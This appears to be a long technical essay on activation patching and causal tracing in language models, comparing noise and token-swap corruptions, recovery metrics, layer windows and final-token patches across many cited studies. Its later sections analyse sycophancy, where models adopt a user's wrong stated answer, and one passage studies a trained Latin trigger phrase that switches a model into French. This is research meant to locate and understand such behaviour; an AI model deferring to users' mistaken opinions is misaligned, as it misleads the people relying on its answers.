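On clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. The swap reverses the roles of the two names, and the heads attended to the new correct name in the usual way. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on the original correct name and 0.21 on the other.

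This split is weak evidence by itself. With the second "John" unreadable, the prompt no longer contains a repeated name, so even an intact mechanism would have little basis for favoring either name. Zhang and Nanda's next experiment gives stronger evidence. They restored the values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. After the swap, this fully restored the logit difference, with a recovery of 1.04. After noise, recovery was only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. They speculate that other corrupted information still reaches the name movers, so correct input from the S-inhibition heads is no longer enough.

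Noise also gave the wrong sign for the effect of head 0.10, which normally helps by detecting the repeated name. Patching it appeared to *hurt* the model's performance. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Noise also did reasonably well at finding heads on this task. With logit difference as the metric, it found every head that the swap found, plus head 3.0, which also belongs to the known mechanism. Which token they corrupted mattered more than whether they used noise or replacement. When they corrupted the first two names instead of the second "John", both methods found all three name movers but no S-inhibition heads. A researcher who uses noise therefore still has to decide what should differ between the runs, even though there is no second prompt to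 write.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways that replacing an activation can harm the output. One is deletion, where the model loses information it needed. The other is what they call spoofing, where the replacement inserts false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different, ordinary input, as a swapped subject does. It can also create a combination of signals that never occurred in training, making later activations incoherent, which is the main worry with noise.

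To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a constant vector, which they trained so that the model's answers would suffer as little as possible once the activation under test was restored. In GPT-2 XL, they then restored five attention layers at a time at the final token:

| Attention layers restored | Recovery with noise | Recovery with trained constant |
|---|---|---|
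| Best window | 20.2% | 42.6% (layers 30 to 34) |
| Average of windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

Here, with noise, many layers appeared to have a small effect, and the best ones had less than half the effect they had with the constant. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the constant, because it was trained to make patches succeed. But Li and Janson measured the results on facts they had not used for training, and the same procedure left layers 15 to 23 with almost no effect, so the sharper contrast between layers with the constant is probably not just a product of the training.

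### How much noise is enough

Noise never removes a name completely. Suppose that the entries of an embedding average zero with standard deviation σ, and that the noise has standard deviation kσ. The original then makes up this share of the noised vector's squared length, on average:

original share = σ² / (σ² + k²σ²) = 1 / (1 + k²)

With noise of one standard deviation (k = 1), half of the vector is still the original, and the model can often recognize the subject. At k = 3, a tenth of the vector is still the original. Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation made the gap between the two runs too small to trace anything. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noise only slightly weaker than three standard deviations can let the model recover the answer. They attribute this finding to Zhang and Nanda, whose paper doesn't test noise levels.

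*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 48 layers has 128 small networks, called experts, in place of one MLP, and uses only eight of them for each token. Lu and colleagues added noise to the subjects of 128 facts, then restored the contribution of one expert in layer 44 at the final token. The last column shows the average gain divided by the average loss.

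| Noise, in standard deviations | Logit difference lost to noise | Logit difference regained by the patch | Cases where the patch helped | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 43% | 8% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.41 | 55% | 8% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.46 | 66% | 8% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.48 | 67% | 8% |

The expert's absolute effect is almost five times as large at four standard deviations of noise as at one, but its effect as a share of the loss hardly changes. Someone who used weak noise and reported only the absolute gain could wrongly dismiss this expert, and with enough such components would conclude that no part of the model matters much. Dividing the gain by the gap fixes this, at least here. Lu and colleagues kept the layer and expert fixed, so the test doesn't show whether weaker noise would have changed which ones they chose.

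Dividing by the gap produces extreme recovery values when the gap is tiny. If the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and 2.9 after noise, a patch that raises it by 0.2 has a recovery of 2, and one that lowers it by 0.2 has a recovery of -2. A few such cases can dominate an average. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge the reliability of sources, reports this problem in a 64-layer model despite using three standard deviations and ten draws. It capped recovery values at the 5th and 95th percentiles to address this.

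Another option is to discard facts that the model still retrieves despite the noise. Lu and colleagues kept a fact only if noise lowered the logit difference by at least 0.5, the clean logit difference was at least 1, and both possible answers were single tokens. They had to go through 390 facts to find 256 usable ones for Qwen3, and 581 to find as many for Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model. So using noise doesn't entirely avoid the selection problem that comes with discarding prompts of unequal length. The filter removes facts that a model can retrieve from a partly unreadable name, and the model may retrieve those facts differently from the rest. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with looser thresholds and got similar results, which makes a strong bias less likely.

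### Restoring several layers at once

The famous peak in the middle MLP layers comes from windows of layers, and the windows themselves make it look stronger. Zhang and Nanda checked this by restoring MLP layers one at a time and adding up the effects of neighbouring layers. If each layer contributed independently, the sum would match the effect of restoring them together. Instead, with noise and probability as the score, the joint peak was higher for every window size:

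| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by sum of single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Single-layer patching showed only a weak peak at layer 15.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons. One is that neighbouring layers can still add corrupted information when a single layer is restored, but not when the whole window is. Part of the peak would then come from removing interference that the noise created. The other is that several layers may jointly perform a step that none of them can perform alone, in which case patching the window detects a real effect that single-layer patching misses.

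Measuring in probability can also inflate a joint effect when layers don't interact. Suppose the correct answer starts at 8.5% and each of five layers adds 0.3 to its log-odds. Patched alone, each layer raises the probability by about 2.6 points, which sums to 13 across the five. Patching all five together raises it by about 21 points, 1.6 times as much, because probability climbs faster as it moves away from zero. This can't fully explain the excess, since joint patching also tended to give higher peaks with other metrics.

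Patching a window of layers can make a weak effect look strong and a single layer look like a group. If only layer 16 mattered, every ten-layer window containing it would show an effect, and the map would show a band ten layers wide. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small. It also helps to remove layers from a successful window one at a time, as Campbell and colleagues did with attention heads in the lying experiment. If removing any one layer makes little difference, the window has not identified a specific layer.

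Small single-layer effects may be partly due to the noise. When Li and Janson used their trained constant instead of noise, restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone at the final token gave a recovery above 8%, far more than restoring the other layers did.

### Causal tracing in newer models

The best-known causal tracing result has been reproduced in different kinds of language model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the method to four models, including diffusion models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models, which the paper interprets as more distributed recall. However, the paper used the same three-standard-deviation noise as Meng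 and colleagues, so its results don't show whether the early site would also appear with a swapped subject.

Lu and colleagues tested whether a layer's effect in restoring a fact could be traced to particular experts in the two mixture-of-experts models. They looked only at the final token, so their results don't bear on the early site. In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 regained 0.90 of the 5.70 lost to noise, and one expert accounted for about half of that. Inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact had no benefit (-0.03, compared with 0.46 for the matching fact), so the patch's effect was specific to the fact. In Mixtral, restoring layer 19 also recovered part of the answer, but the expert they singled out did worse than the other active expert, though the two together did better than other pairs. A layer's effect can therefore come from one strong component or from several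 acting together. Even in Qwen3, the single-expert patch never made the correct answer the model's top prediction.

Unlike either of those studies, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared noise with real words. It studied Gaperon-8B, which its developers had trained to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin trigger phrase. Kulumba and colleagues first replaced the phrase's embeddings entirely with noise. Six of the ten resulting outputs they read were degenerate, with repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags. They then repeated their main measurements using the embeddings of random common words, such as "the" and "of", instead of noise.

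Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at the final token, one layer at a time. At layers 7, 15 and 31, recovery differed by no more than about 3 percentage points between the two corruptions. At layer 3, it was 1% with noise and 47% with common words. The researchers explain that attention heads in layers 4 to 7 still attend to the trigger positions after the patch. The heads add meaningless values to the restored state when those positions contain noise, but much of the restored signal survives when they contain common words.

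From the noise map, a researcher would conclude that almost nothing about the trigger has reached the final token by layer 3, although the state there can already produce nearly half of the effect. This error in depth affects the early layers, exactly where a researcher would look for the start of a failure. Replacing the nine tokens with nine common-word tokens is an easy check, because it keeps the length the same and requires no second prompt. A string of random function words is still not natural text, but each embedding is one the model was trained with.

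### What noise leaves out of a failure caused by wording

In the Canberra case, the obvious way to apply causal tracing is to add noise to "Australia" in the success prompt. The model would then fail because it couldn't tell which country the question was about. In the real failure prompt, "Australia" is readable, and the model fails because the user has suggested Sydney. Restoring the state at "Australia" could therefore repair the noised run completely but have no effect on the real failure.

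The resulting map might accurately show how the model recalls capitals, but it would be a false localization if taken to show where the opinion overrides the correct answer. Neither run contains an opinion, so a head that copies "Sydney" to the final token has nothing to copy, and no patch between the runs could reveal that head at any noise level.

Adding noise to the opinion comes closer. If the researcher adds noise to "Sydney" in the failure prompt and the model answers Canberra again, the noised run can serve as the source run, because all its tokens align with those of the ordinary failure prompt. Patching from it into the ordinary run would show where information from "Sydney" has an effect. The researcher could then replace "Sydney" with several ordinary words of the same token length and check whether patching has an effect in the same places. But both runs would contain "I think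 it is", so the comparison couldn't show what those words contribute, or what changes when the question starts six tokens later.

For many rewordings, there is no one word that can be corrupted to reproduce the failure. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" correctly but fails on "Which city is Australia's seat of government?" Adding noise to "capital" in the first question would make that word unreadable to the model, but the second question is readable and the model gets it wrong for some other reason. The activations that produce that wrong answer occur only when the model runs on the second question, so the researcher has to use it as the failure prompt and deal with the difference in length.

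## Copying the final-token state from a differently worded prompt

A researcher who can't match the tokens of two prompts can instead patch just the final token. Every prompt has one, and in the Canberra case it is ":" in both. The model predicts the first token of its answer from that position, so a patch there is likely to have an effect. The method also takes little compute, since a 32-layer model needs only 32 patches per pair of prompts. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) compared 18 models on 15 datasets with patches at this position alone.

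The drawback is that some of the effect is a mathematical certainty, and it appears whatever caused the failure.

### Why late-layer recovery is certain

After the last layer, the model computes its logits from the final token's residual stream and nothing else:

logits = W · norm(h)

Here h is that residual stream, norm rescales it, and W is the matrix that turns it into one score per token in the vocabulary. Both runs use the same W and the same norm. If a patch replaces h with the source's h, the patched logits are therefore the source's logits, and the patched logit difference equals the one on the success prompt:

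recovery = (success - failure) / (success - failure) = 1

Copying the final token's last-layer state gives full recovery for any two prompts whose logit differences are not already equal. Copying that state from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into the Canberra failure prompt would make the model answer Paris. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a recovery of exactly 1.000 from a last-layer patch in Mamba-130M, and treats it only as a check that the method works. Mamba isn't a transformer, but its last layer also feeds straight into the output.

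The start of the curve is fixed too. Before the first layer, the final token's state is the embedding of ":", which is the same in both prompts (apart from the position vector in models like GPT-2). Recovery therefore starts at about 0 and ends at 1 for every pair, and only the layer where it begins to rise is informative. According to *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), a rise before the last layer means that the final token already has the information it needs and that no later layer adds anything that conflicts with it.

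In the Canberra case, later layers can easily add conflicting information. After a patch at layer 6, attention heads in layer 7 and above still read the failure prompt, including "Sydney". In the earlier example, one head in layer 6 and another in layer 10 can each write "Sydney" at the final token. Copying the success state into the failure run therefore works only from layer 10 onwards, whereas the reverse patch produces the wrong answer from layer 6. A researcher who ran only the success-to-failure patch would place the loss four layers too late.

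*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies models told not to use a certain word, and copies the final-token state from a run without that instruction into a run with it. In layers 0 to 17, the patch changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01, because later layers could still read the instruction at other positions. Where the model had obeyed, the patch raised the probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27, the last layer. The paper concludes that layers 20 to 27 carry the difference between obeying and disobeying. But a last-layer patch always reproduces the average gap in the word's probability between the two prompts, which is the 0.38, so the finding is that the effect starts at around layer 18.

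### What happens at earlier tokens

Patching only the final token also misses everything that happens before information gets there. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) patched a Llama model on problems that require adding a number to a starting day of the week. At the final token, the number appeared at layer 15 and the answer at around layer 18, but the starting day never appeared as a separate quantity. Patches could isolate the starting day only at its own token, and they stopped working there after layers 15 to 17. This is probably because a head in layer 18 copies the day to the final token, where the answer forms at once.

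Likewise, if the opinion about Sydney first changes the state at "Australia", a final-token map shows no effect until the layer where information from that state reaches the final token. Patching the question's other tokens as well can reveal this earlier change, and is possible here because both prompts end in the same question.

### From a chain of thought to a direct answer

A researcher who patches only the final token of the destination can choose any token as the source. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) did this on a large scale in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought), and the other asked for only the final number.

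Mehrafarin and colleagues saved the residual stream at every token the model wrote in the chain-of-thought run. They then copied one state at a time into the final token of the direct prompt, at the same layer, and let the model write up to 400 tokens. They repeated this for every saved token, at every second layer and at the last layer. They chose the final token because patches there had the largest effect in a trial on 64 questions. One would expect this, because the final token is the only position where a late-layer patch overwrites the output.

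| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with direct prompt | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Correct with chain of thought | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Problems where at least one patch led to the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Average success of patches in early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Average success in middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Average success in late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that single hidden states often contain enough information to solve the problem, even when the written reasoning ended in a wrong answer. The patch could work in at least three ways. It could restore an answer that the model had computed in the direct run and then lost. It could import an answer that the model had worked out in writing during the longer run. Or it could simply make the model start writing out its reasoning, so that it solves the problem afresh after the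 patch.

Most of the evidence suggests that the patched model solves the problem afresh. In Llama, patches that led to full written reasoning gave the correct answer 62.5% of the time. Patches that led to a short final answer were right only 10.8% of the time, barely better than the direct prompt alone. States from the first quarter of the chain of thought, before most of the calculation, worked better than states from the last quarter (33.6% compared with 22.0%). States from verbs worked better than states from the results of calculations (41.8% compared with 19.2%). A fresh attempt would also explain how a patch can fix a problem that the original chain of thought got wrong.

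Qwen's best layer was its last, with an average success of 35.3%. A last-layer patch can change only the first token of the reply, because no later layer reads the copied state. From the second token onwards, the model works from the direct prompt and what it has already written. In one example, Llama's chain of thought wrongly put the profit on a renovated house at $120,000. After a patch at layer 32, the model's last, the direct reply began with "increases" and went on to reach the correct $70,000. The patch can have supplied only the word "increases". Forcing the same first token without patching would be an easy way to test this, but Mehrafarin and colleagues don't report such a test.

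Some patches probably copy over a finished answer. When the model was limited to fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, patching in states from the last quarter of the reasoning solved the most problems, though only after a search over at least 50 combinations of token and layer. But this experiment can't show that the direct run contained an answer that was later lost, because every source state comes from a run that was already writing out its reasoning.

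### Thousands of tries per problem

The 99.5% figure counts a problem as solved if *any* patch worked, and there were a great many patches. In a sample of 100 problems, about 65,000 patches succeeded in Llama, or 650 per problem. With an average success rate of about 27%, that implies roughly 2,400 attempts per problem. If each attempt succeeds by luck with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

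1 - (1 - p)ᴺ

With N = 2,400 attempts, a success rate of one in 500 per attempt gives a 99% chance of at least one success. This overstates the chance because neighbouring tokens have similar states, so the attempts aren't independent. Still, one might see a number near 100% even if useful states were rare.

Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the patches had succeeded by luck. They replaced the state in each of the 65,000 successful patches with a random vector of the same length, and 20.7% still gave the correct answer. When they used a vector halfway towards random (a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the original), 67.0% did. This is good evidence that the content of the state matters for most successful patches.

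However, this control doesn't measure how much of the 99.5% is due to luck. They left out patches that had failed because noise might turn some of those failures into successes by chance, but a control for the 99.5% needs to count those chance successes. A fair comparison would make the same 2,400 attempts at each problem with random vectors and report how many problems were solved at least once. That number could be high, given how often random vectors worked in the sample.

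Fixing one location for all problems gives a more trustworthy figure. The best single combination of token position and layer in the first quarter of the reasoning solved 71% or 80% of problems, depending on the maximum reply length. No single combination from the other three quarters solved more than 24%. These numbers are probably a little too high, because the best combination was chosen on the same problems it was scored on. Choosing the location on half of the problems and testing it on the other half would fix that.

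### Copying a question instead of an answer

Variengien and Winsor found a cleaner case in which the copied state is an instruction. Their prompts contain a text, such as a short story, and a request for something in it. For example, the source might be a story set in Paris with a request for the city, and the destination a story about Christopher in Valencia with a request for the main character's name. They copied the final-token state from one prompt into another at each layer of Pythia-2.8b, and got three different results depending on the layer.

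| Layer of the patch | What the model answers | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | The destination's question about the destination's story | Christopher |
| 15 to 16 | The source's question about the destination's story | Valencia |
| After 27 | The source's question about the source's story | Paris |

The late result is guaranteed. The middle result, called request-patching, is surprising because "Valencia" is not the answer to either prompt. By layer 15, the final token's state contains the question but not yet the answer, so the model applies the source prompt's question to the other prompt's story.

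Request-patching worked in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task where the model was accurate enough to test. In these, the patched model gave the answer to the source's question about the destination's text at least 70% of the probability it normally gives a correct answer. The patch worked even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state seems to represent the question's meaning rather than the prompt's layout. The patched model also behaved fairly normally. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found that the late layers' attention patterns and effects on the output differed by less than 12% from those on an ordinary prompt that combined the destination's story with the source's question.

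The patch also repaired failures. Distracting text inserted into the story prompts led the models to name the wrong city, reducing Pythia-12b's accuracy to 15.5%. Patching in the final-token state from a single trusted prompt raised it to 97.5%. A different distracting text cut the accuracy of the much smaller Pythia-410m to 0%, and the patch raised it to 70.5%. The trusted prompt had its own story, so it couldn't have supplied the right cities. The models must have read them from the failure prompts. This means the distraction had mainly changed what the final-token state directed the models to retrieve.

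The Canberra experiment can't show whether the patch copied a question or a finished answer, because both prompts contain the same question and the model should output "Canberra" in either case. A source prompt about another country, such as "What is the capital of France? Answer:", would help. If patching from it at a middle layer makes the model output "Canberra", the patch restored the task and the model computed the answer after the patch. If the model outputs "Paris", the copied state already contained either the answer or the country.

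### Does the source have to match?

Taking the source from a different problem is a general way to test what a patch carries. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this for patches to attention heads. Its control source follows the same rule as the matched source but uses entirely different tokens, so any remaining recovery must come from something independent of the tokens, such as the rule. As a second control, the paper patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads. It credits the heads it is studying only if the matched source does better than both controls.

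Patching from a matching source often works only slightly better than patching from a mismatched one. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) tested patches on chain-of-thought runs, including a Qwen model's runs on a set of puzzles. Patching from a successful run on the same puzzle recovered the answer in 60% of 30 cases, compared with 43% when the successful run was on a different puzzle. In a similar test on 31 cases, the recovery rate was 61% with the matching state, 55% with one fixed state used for every puzzle, and 16% with a vector of zeros. Another audit, of 50 cases, found rates of 28% with the matching source, 24% with a random one, and 18% with zeros.

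These samples are small, and the 55% has a confidence interval from 38% to 71%. But the results suggest that much of the recovery depended little on the particular problem. Mehrafarin and colleagues don't report patches from another question's chain of thought, which would be the most direct test of whether their states carry solutions or just lead the model to start reasoning.

### A prompt that the patch should leave alone

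In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) examined specificity by varying the destination prompt rather than the source. They studied questions with an unstated constraint, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Each of the 100 scenarios also has a version where the constraint no longer applies and a version that states it outright.

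The researchers copied the final-token state from the version with the stated constraint into each of the other two versions. They patched one layer per model, where a linear probe was best at detecting whether the constraint applied. The score was the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting wrong one, in nats (a gain of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). To count as a repair, a patch had to raise the score by more than 1.0 nat where the constraint applied and change it by no more than 1.0 nat where it didn't.

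| Model and layer | Destination prompt | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, layer 27 | Constraint applies | 1.40 | 7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B, layer 27 | Constraint removed | 1.66 | 0.82 | -0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 20 | Constraint applies | 0.49 | 0.42 | -0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 20 | Constraint removed | 0.05 | 0.07 | +0.03 |

Qwen3-14B passed. The small change in the second row is more informative than the large one in the first, because a patch that simply copied in a finished answer like "drive" should also have pushed the model strongly towards that answer when the constraint was gone. The result is therefore better evidence of a real repair than high recovery alone would be.

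I would still want to see more than averages, which is a problem the paper could easily fix.

The patch halved the average gap where the constraint was gone, but Li and colleagues don't say how many answers it turned from right to wrong. They also patched all 100 scenarios, although Qwen3-14B already answered correctly in 76% of trials where the constraint applied, so the +6.38 isn't specific to the failures.

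The absence of an effect in GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues conclude that the model represents the constraint but doesn't use it in its decision. Yet a patch after the last layer, four layers later, would have reproduced the gap from the prompt that states the constraint. If that gap is larger than the unpatched prompt's, the effect must begin after layer 20, as later layers read the constraint from other tokens, and the single-layer patch would have missed it. If it is no larger, there was no effect to recover. Li and colleagues don't report this gap, though they acknowledge that patching several layers might reveal a repair.

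In its methods section, the paper also mentions a control that shuffles the sources between scenarios, as well as tests of other layers and positions, but it gives no results for them. It is therefore unclear whether Qwen3-14B would have done as well with a stated constraint from another scenario as it did with the one about the car wash.

### Early-layer and full-sequence controls

Other common controls vary the layer or the number of positions. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) used both controls on models that take speech as input and often ignore tone of voice. They paired recordings that had the same or nearly the same words but differed in intonation or emotion, then copied the final-token state from one recording's run into the other's. The table shows how far this shifted the log-odds between the two possible labels in each direction.

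| Model and contrast | Late layer, final token only | Late layer, all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, question or statement | +1.15 / -1.15 | +1.15 / -0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, neutral or angry | +3.37 / -3.38 | +3.23 / -1.20 |
| Phi-4, question or statement | +1.69 / -1.80 | +3.19 / +1.65 |
| Phi-4, happy or sad | +1.00 / -1.08 | -0.10 / -2.89 |

Patching the final token at layer 1 had almost no effect. Peng and Nuchged take this to show that swapping hidden states does not by itself shift the answer. But after one layer, the final token has taken in very little of the recording, and all later layers still attend to the destination's recording. The layer-1 effect would therefore be close to zero almost regardless of what the late patch does, so this is a weak control.

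The symmetry of the final-token shifts is also less informative than it looks. If the state is copied after the last layer, the shift equals the source's score minus the destination's score, so swapping the two runs must reverse its sign exactly. The patches in Qwen2.5-Omni were close to that point, at layer 26 of 28. Those in Phi-4 were at layer 25 of 32, which leaves more layers that could break the symmetry.

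The full-sequence patch should be just as predictable, because copying every token's state at one layer replaces everything that the later layers read. The model should give exactly the source's output, and the two shifts should again be equal and opposite. In Phi-4, however, both shifts for questions and statements were positive. Peng and Nuchged say this is expected when a patch replaces many states, and see it as further evidence that the final token is the position that matters. A mismatch between positions is a more likely explanation. Recordings differ in duration and probably in their number of tokens, and they don't explain how they matched them. Between prompts of equal length, a full-sequence patch is a good test of the code, because any output other than the source's means that some states were copied to the wrong place or not copied at all.

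## A user's stated opinion: two comparison prompts give two locations

Patching finds only what differs between two runs, so the comparison prompt determines what a patching map shows. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which should continue with "Rome". They describe three comparisons that each trace something different.

| Prompts compared | What differs | What patching can locate |
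|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" | The landmark | Where the model handles the landmark and recalls its location |
| "The Colosseum is in" and "Il Colosseo è dentro" | The language | Where the model represents the language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of" | The attribute | Where the model settles which fact to recall |

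The model may use the same recall machinery for the Italian prompt as for the English one. If so, that machinery won't appear on the language map, and anyone who used the map to find factual recall would look in the wrong place. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using small changes while exploring, trying several comparison prompts, and not extending the result to other kinds of prompts.

In the Canberra case, the obvious comparison prompt is the same question without "I think it is Sydney." Adding that sentence shows that the user has a view, names a city, makes that city a wrong answer, and moves the question later in the prompt. A patch that brings back "Canberra" may have undone any of these changes.

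### Adding an opinion or swapping two labels

Chen and colleagues dealt with this by copying activations from one success run into two destinations. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one of their questions, the correct option is (D), helium. The opinion prompt adds "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is hydrogen. The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion and swaps the letters of helium and hydrogen without moving their text, so B becomes the correct answer. The model answers B to both prompts, which is wrong for the opinion prompt and correct for the label-swapped one.

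The prompts end with the opening of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the model's choice of letter. Chen and colleagues copied the final token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the other two runs, layer by layer, and measured how far the answer moved back towards D. In the opinion run, recovery began to rise at around layer 12. In the label-swapped run, it stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17.

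The second curve shows that copying the plain run's state at layer 14 didn't move the label-swapped run towards D. It should have done so if that state already contained "D", so the patch at layer 14 can't have repaired the opinion run by supplying the letter. More likely, the copied state lacked the opinion, so the patch erased what the opinion had added to the final token, and the layers from 17 onwards then retrieved the letter as usual.

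Layers 12 and 17 are therefore both correct locations, but for different events. At around layer 12, the opinion starts to affect the final token in a way that patching can undo, and at layer 17 the letter reaches that token. A researcher who had only the opinion curve might conclude that the model picks its letter from layer 12 onwards. With only the label-swap curve, they would miss the opinion's earlier influence.

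Chen and colleagues checked layer 17 with the logit lens, which needs no patching. It applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. In the plain run, the correct letter's probability was 0.23 after layer 16, about the 0.25 expected by chance, and first exceeded 0.4 after layer 17. The logit lens can't detect the opinion at layer 12 because it isn't yet in a form that the output step can decode.

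Layer 12 is a less certain location than layer 17, because after a patch at an earlier layer, later attention heads can write the opinion to the final token again. Patching from the opinion run into the plain run would show how early the final token contains enough information to produce the wrong answer.

### The choice of option may come earlier

The label swap also can't detect information that is the same in both runs. Helium is the right answer in both the plain and the label-swapped prompt, and its text is in the same place. If the final token's state at layer 10 encoded "the answer is helium" or "the answer is the fourth option", copying that state between the two runs would change nothing. The jump at layer 17 shows when the letter reaches the final token, but the model could have computed that the answer is helium at an earlier layer.

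Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found evidence of such an earlier choice in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes to identify the winning option from the residual stream at tokens after the list of options, then reassigned the letters without moving the text and applied the same probes. At the line break after the last option, the probes could still identify which option had won, mainly in the middle layers, but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, probes in late layers identified the new letter but not the option.

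Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option and then attach its letter. They warn that experiments which intervene mainly at the last token may miss the selection step. Probes show only that information is present, so the models may not use what the probes found at the line break. Even so, "the answer is retrieved at layer 17" is too broad a reading of the label-swap curve.

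Swapping the text of two options while leaving the letters in place would change both the winning option and the letter. Chen and colleagues already used such prompts to screen their questions, keeping only those where the model followed every swap. Patching between these prompts at both the line break and the final token would be a natural way to look for the earlier choice.

The order of the prompt also matters. Sun and colleagues put their persuasive passage before the options, so the option tokens could attend to it, and they found the misleading signal at those tokens. An opinion that follows the options can't affect the option tokens, because no token can attend to later ones. Even with identical wording, it has to reach the answer by another route.

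### Which heads carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues next patched the output of one attention head at a time, again at the final token and into both destinations. In layer 17 and above, heads that mattered for the opinion also mattered for the label swap, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two effects. In layers 0 to 16, the correlation was only 0.26, because some heads had a large effect on the opinion run and almost none on the label-swapped run.

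They call the late group answer retrieval heads and the early group opinion heads. Probes support these names. The output of the opinion heads showed which letter the user had named, but gave little indication of the correct letter. The output of the answer retrieval heads showed which letter the model was about to give, right or wrong.

Without the label swap, both groups would have looked like sycophancy heads. The late group does take part in the failure, so the opinion map isn't false. But these heads seem to retrieve answers whether or not the prompt contains an opinion, so disabling them to stop sycophancy would probably damage the model's ability to answer questions in general.

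Copying the outputs of just four opinion heads from the plain run reduced the share of answers that followed the user from 100% to 13.5%. The share starts at 100% because Chen and colleagues kept only questions where the opinion had changed the answer. They also set heads' outputs to zero, a cruder test because it removes everything a head does, not just its response to the opinion. In the other two models, a similar effect required more heads.

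| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the label-swap patch starts to work | 17 | 18 | 28 |
| Answers still following the user after patching the top heads | 13.5% (4 heads) | 18.6% (10 heads) | 23.0% (10 heads) |
| Largest gain in accuracy with the opinion from zeroing one head, in percentage points | 44 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| Largest loss of accuracy without the opinion from zeroing one head, in percentage points | 6 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

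In Gemma, the share fell to 13.1% with ten more heads. Chen and colleagues describe the signal in Mistral and Gemma as distributed over a broader set of heads. That is true relative to Llama, but ten heads are about 1% of the 1,024 in Mistral and 1.5% of the 672 in Gemma. Testing heads one at a time would make the signal in both models look more diffuse than it is.

These figures also come from a selected sample. Among questions that Llama answered correctly under every swap, a wrong opinion changed the answer in 32.8%. For each of those, Chen and colleagues used the wrong option that had the strongest effect. The heads might matter less where an opinion is only just strong enough to change the answer.

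### Repeated words and bare doubt

The wording of these prompts allows a simpler explanation. The user's sentence is "I believe the answer is (B)", and the reply opens with "I believe the answer is (". Induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase the way it continued the first time, could produce the B even if the model made no use of the fact that B was the user's opinion.

Chen and colleagues ruled this out fairly convincingly. In one variation, the user described the option instead of naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars," so the opinion shared no content words with the option and didn't contain its letter. The effects of the early heads still correlated at 0.86 with those in the original format, and eight of the top ten heads were the same. None of the ten behaved like an induction head on sequences of random tokens.

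Two other variations also shared eight of the top ten heads with the original. In one, the user rejected the model's correct first answer and proposed a different one (correlation 0.73). The other used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with no options or letters (correlation 0.85).

When the user expressed doubt without proposing an answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), the correlation fell to 0.27, and only four of the top ten heads were the same. Several of the new heads encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. Both kinds of prompt make the model abandon a correct answer, but the heads located with one would be largely wrong for the other.

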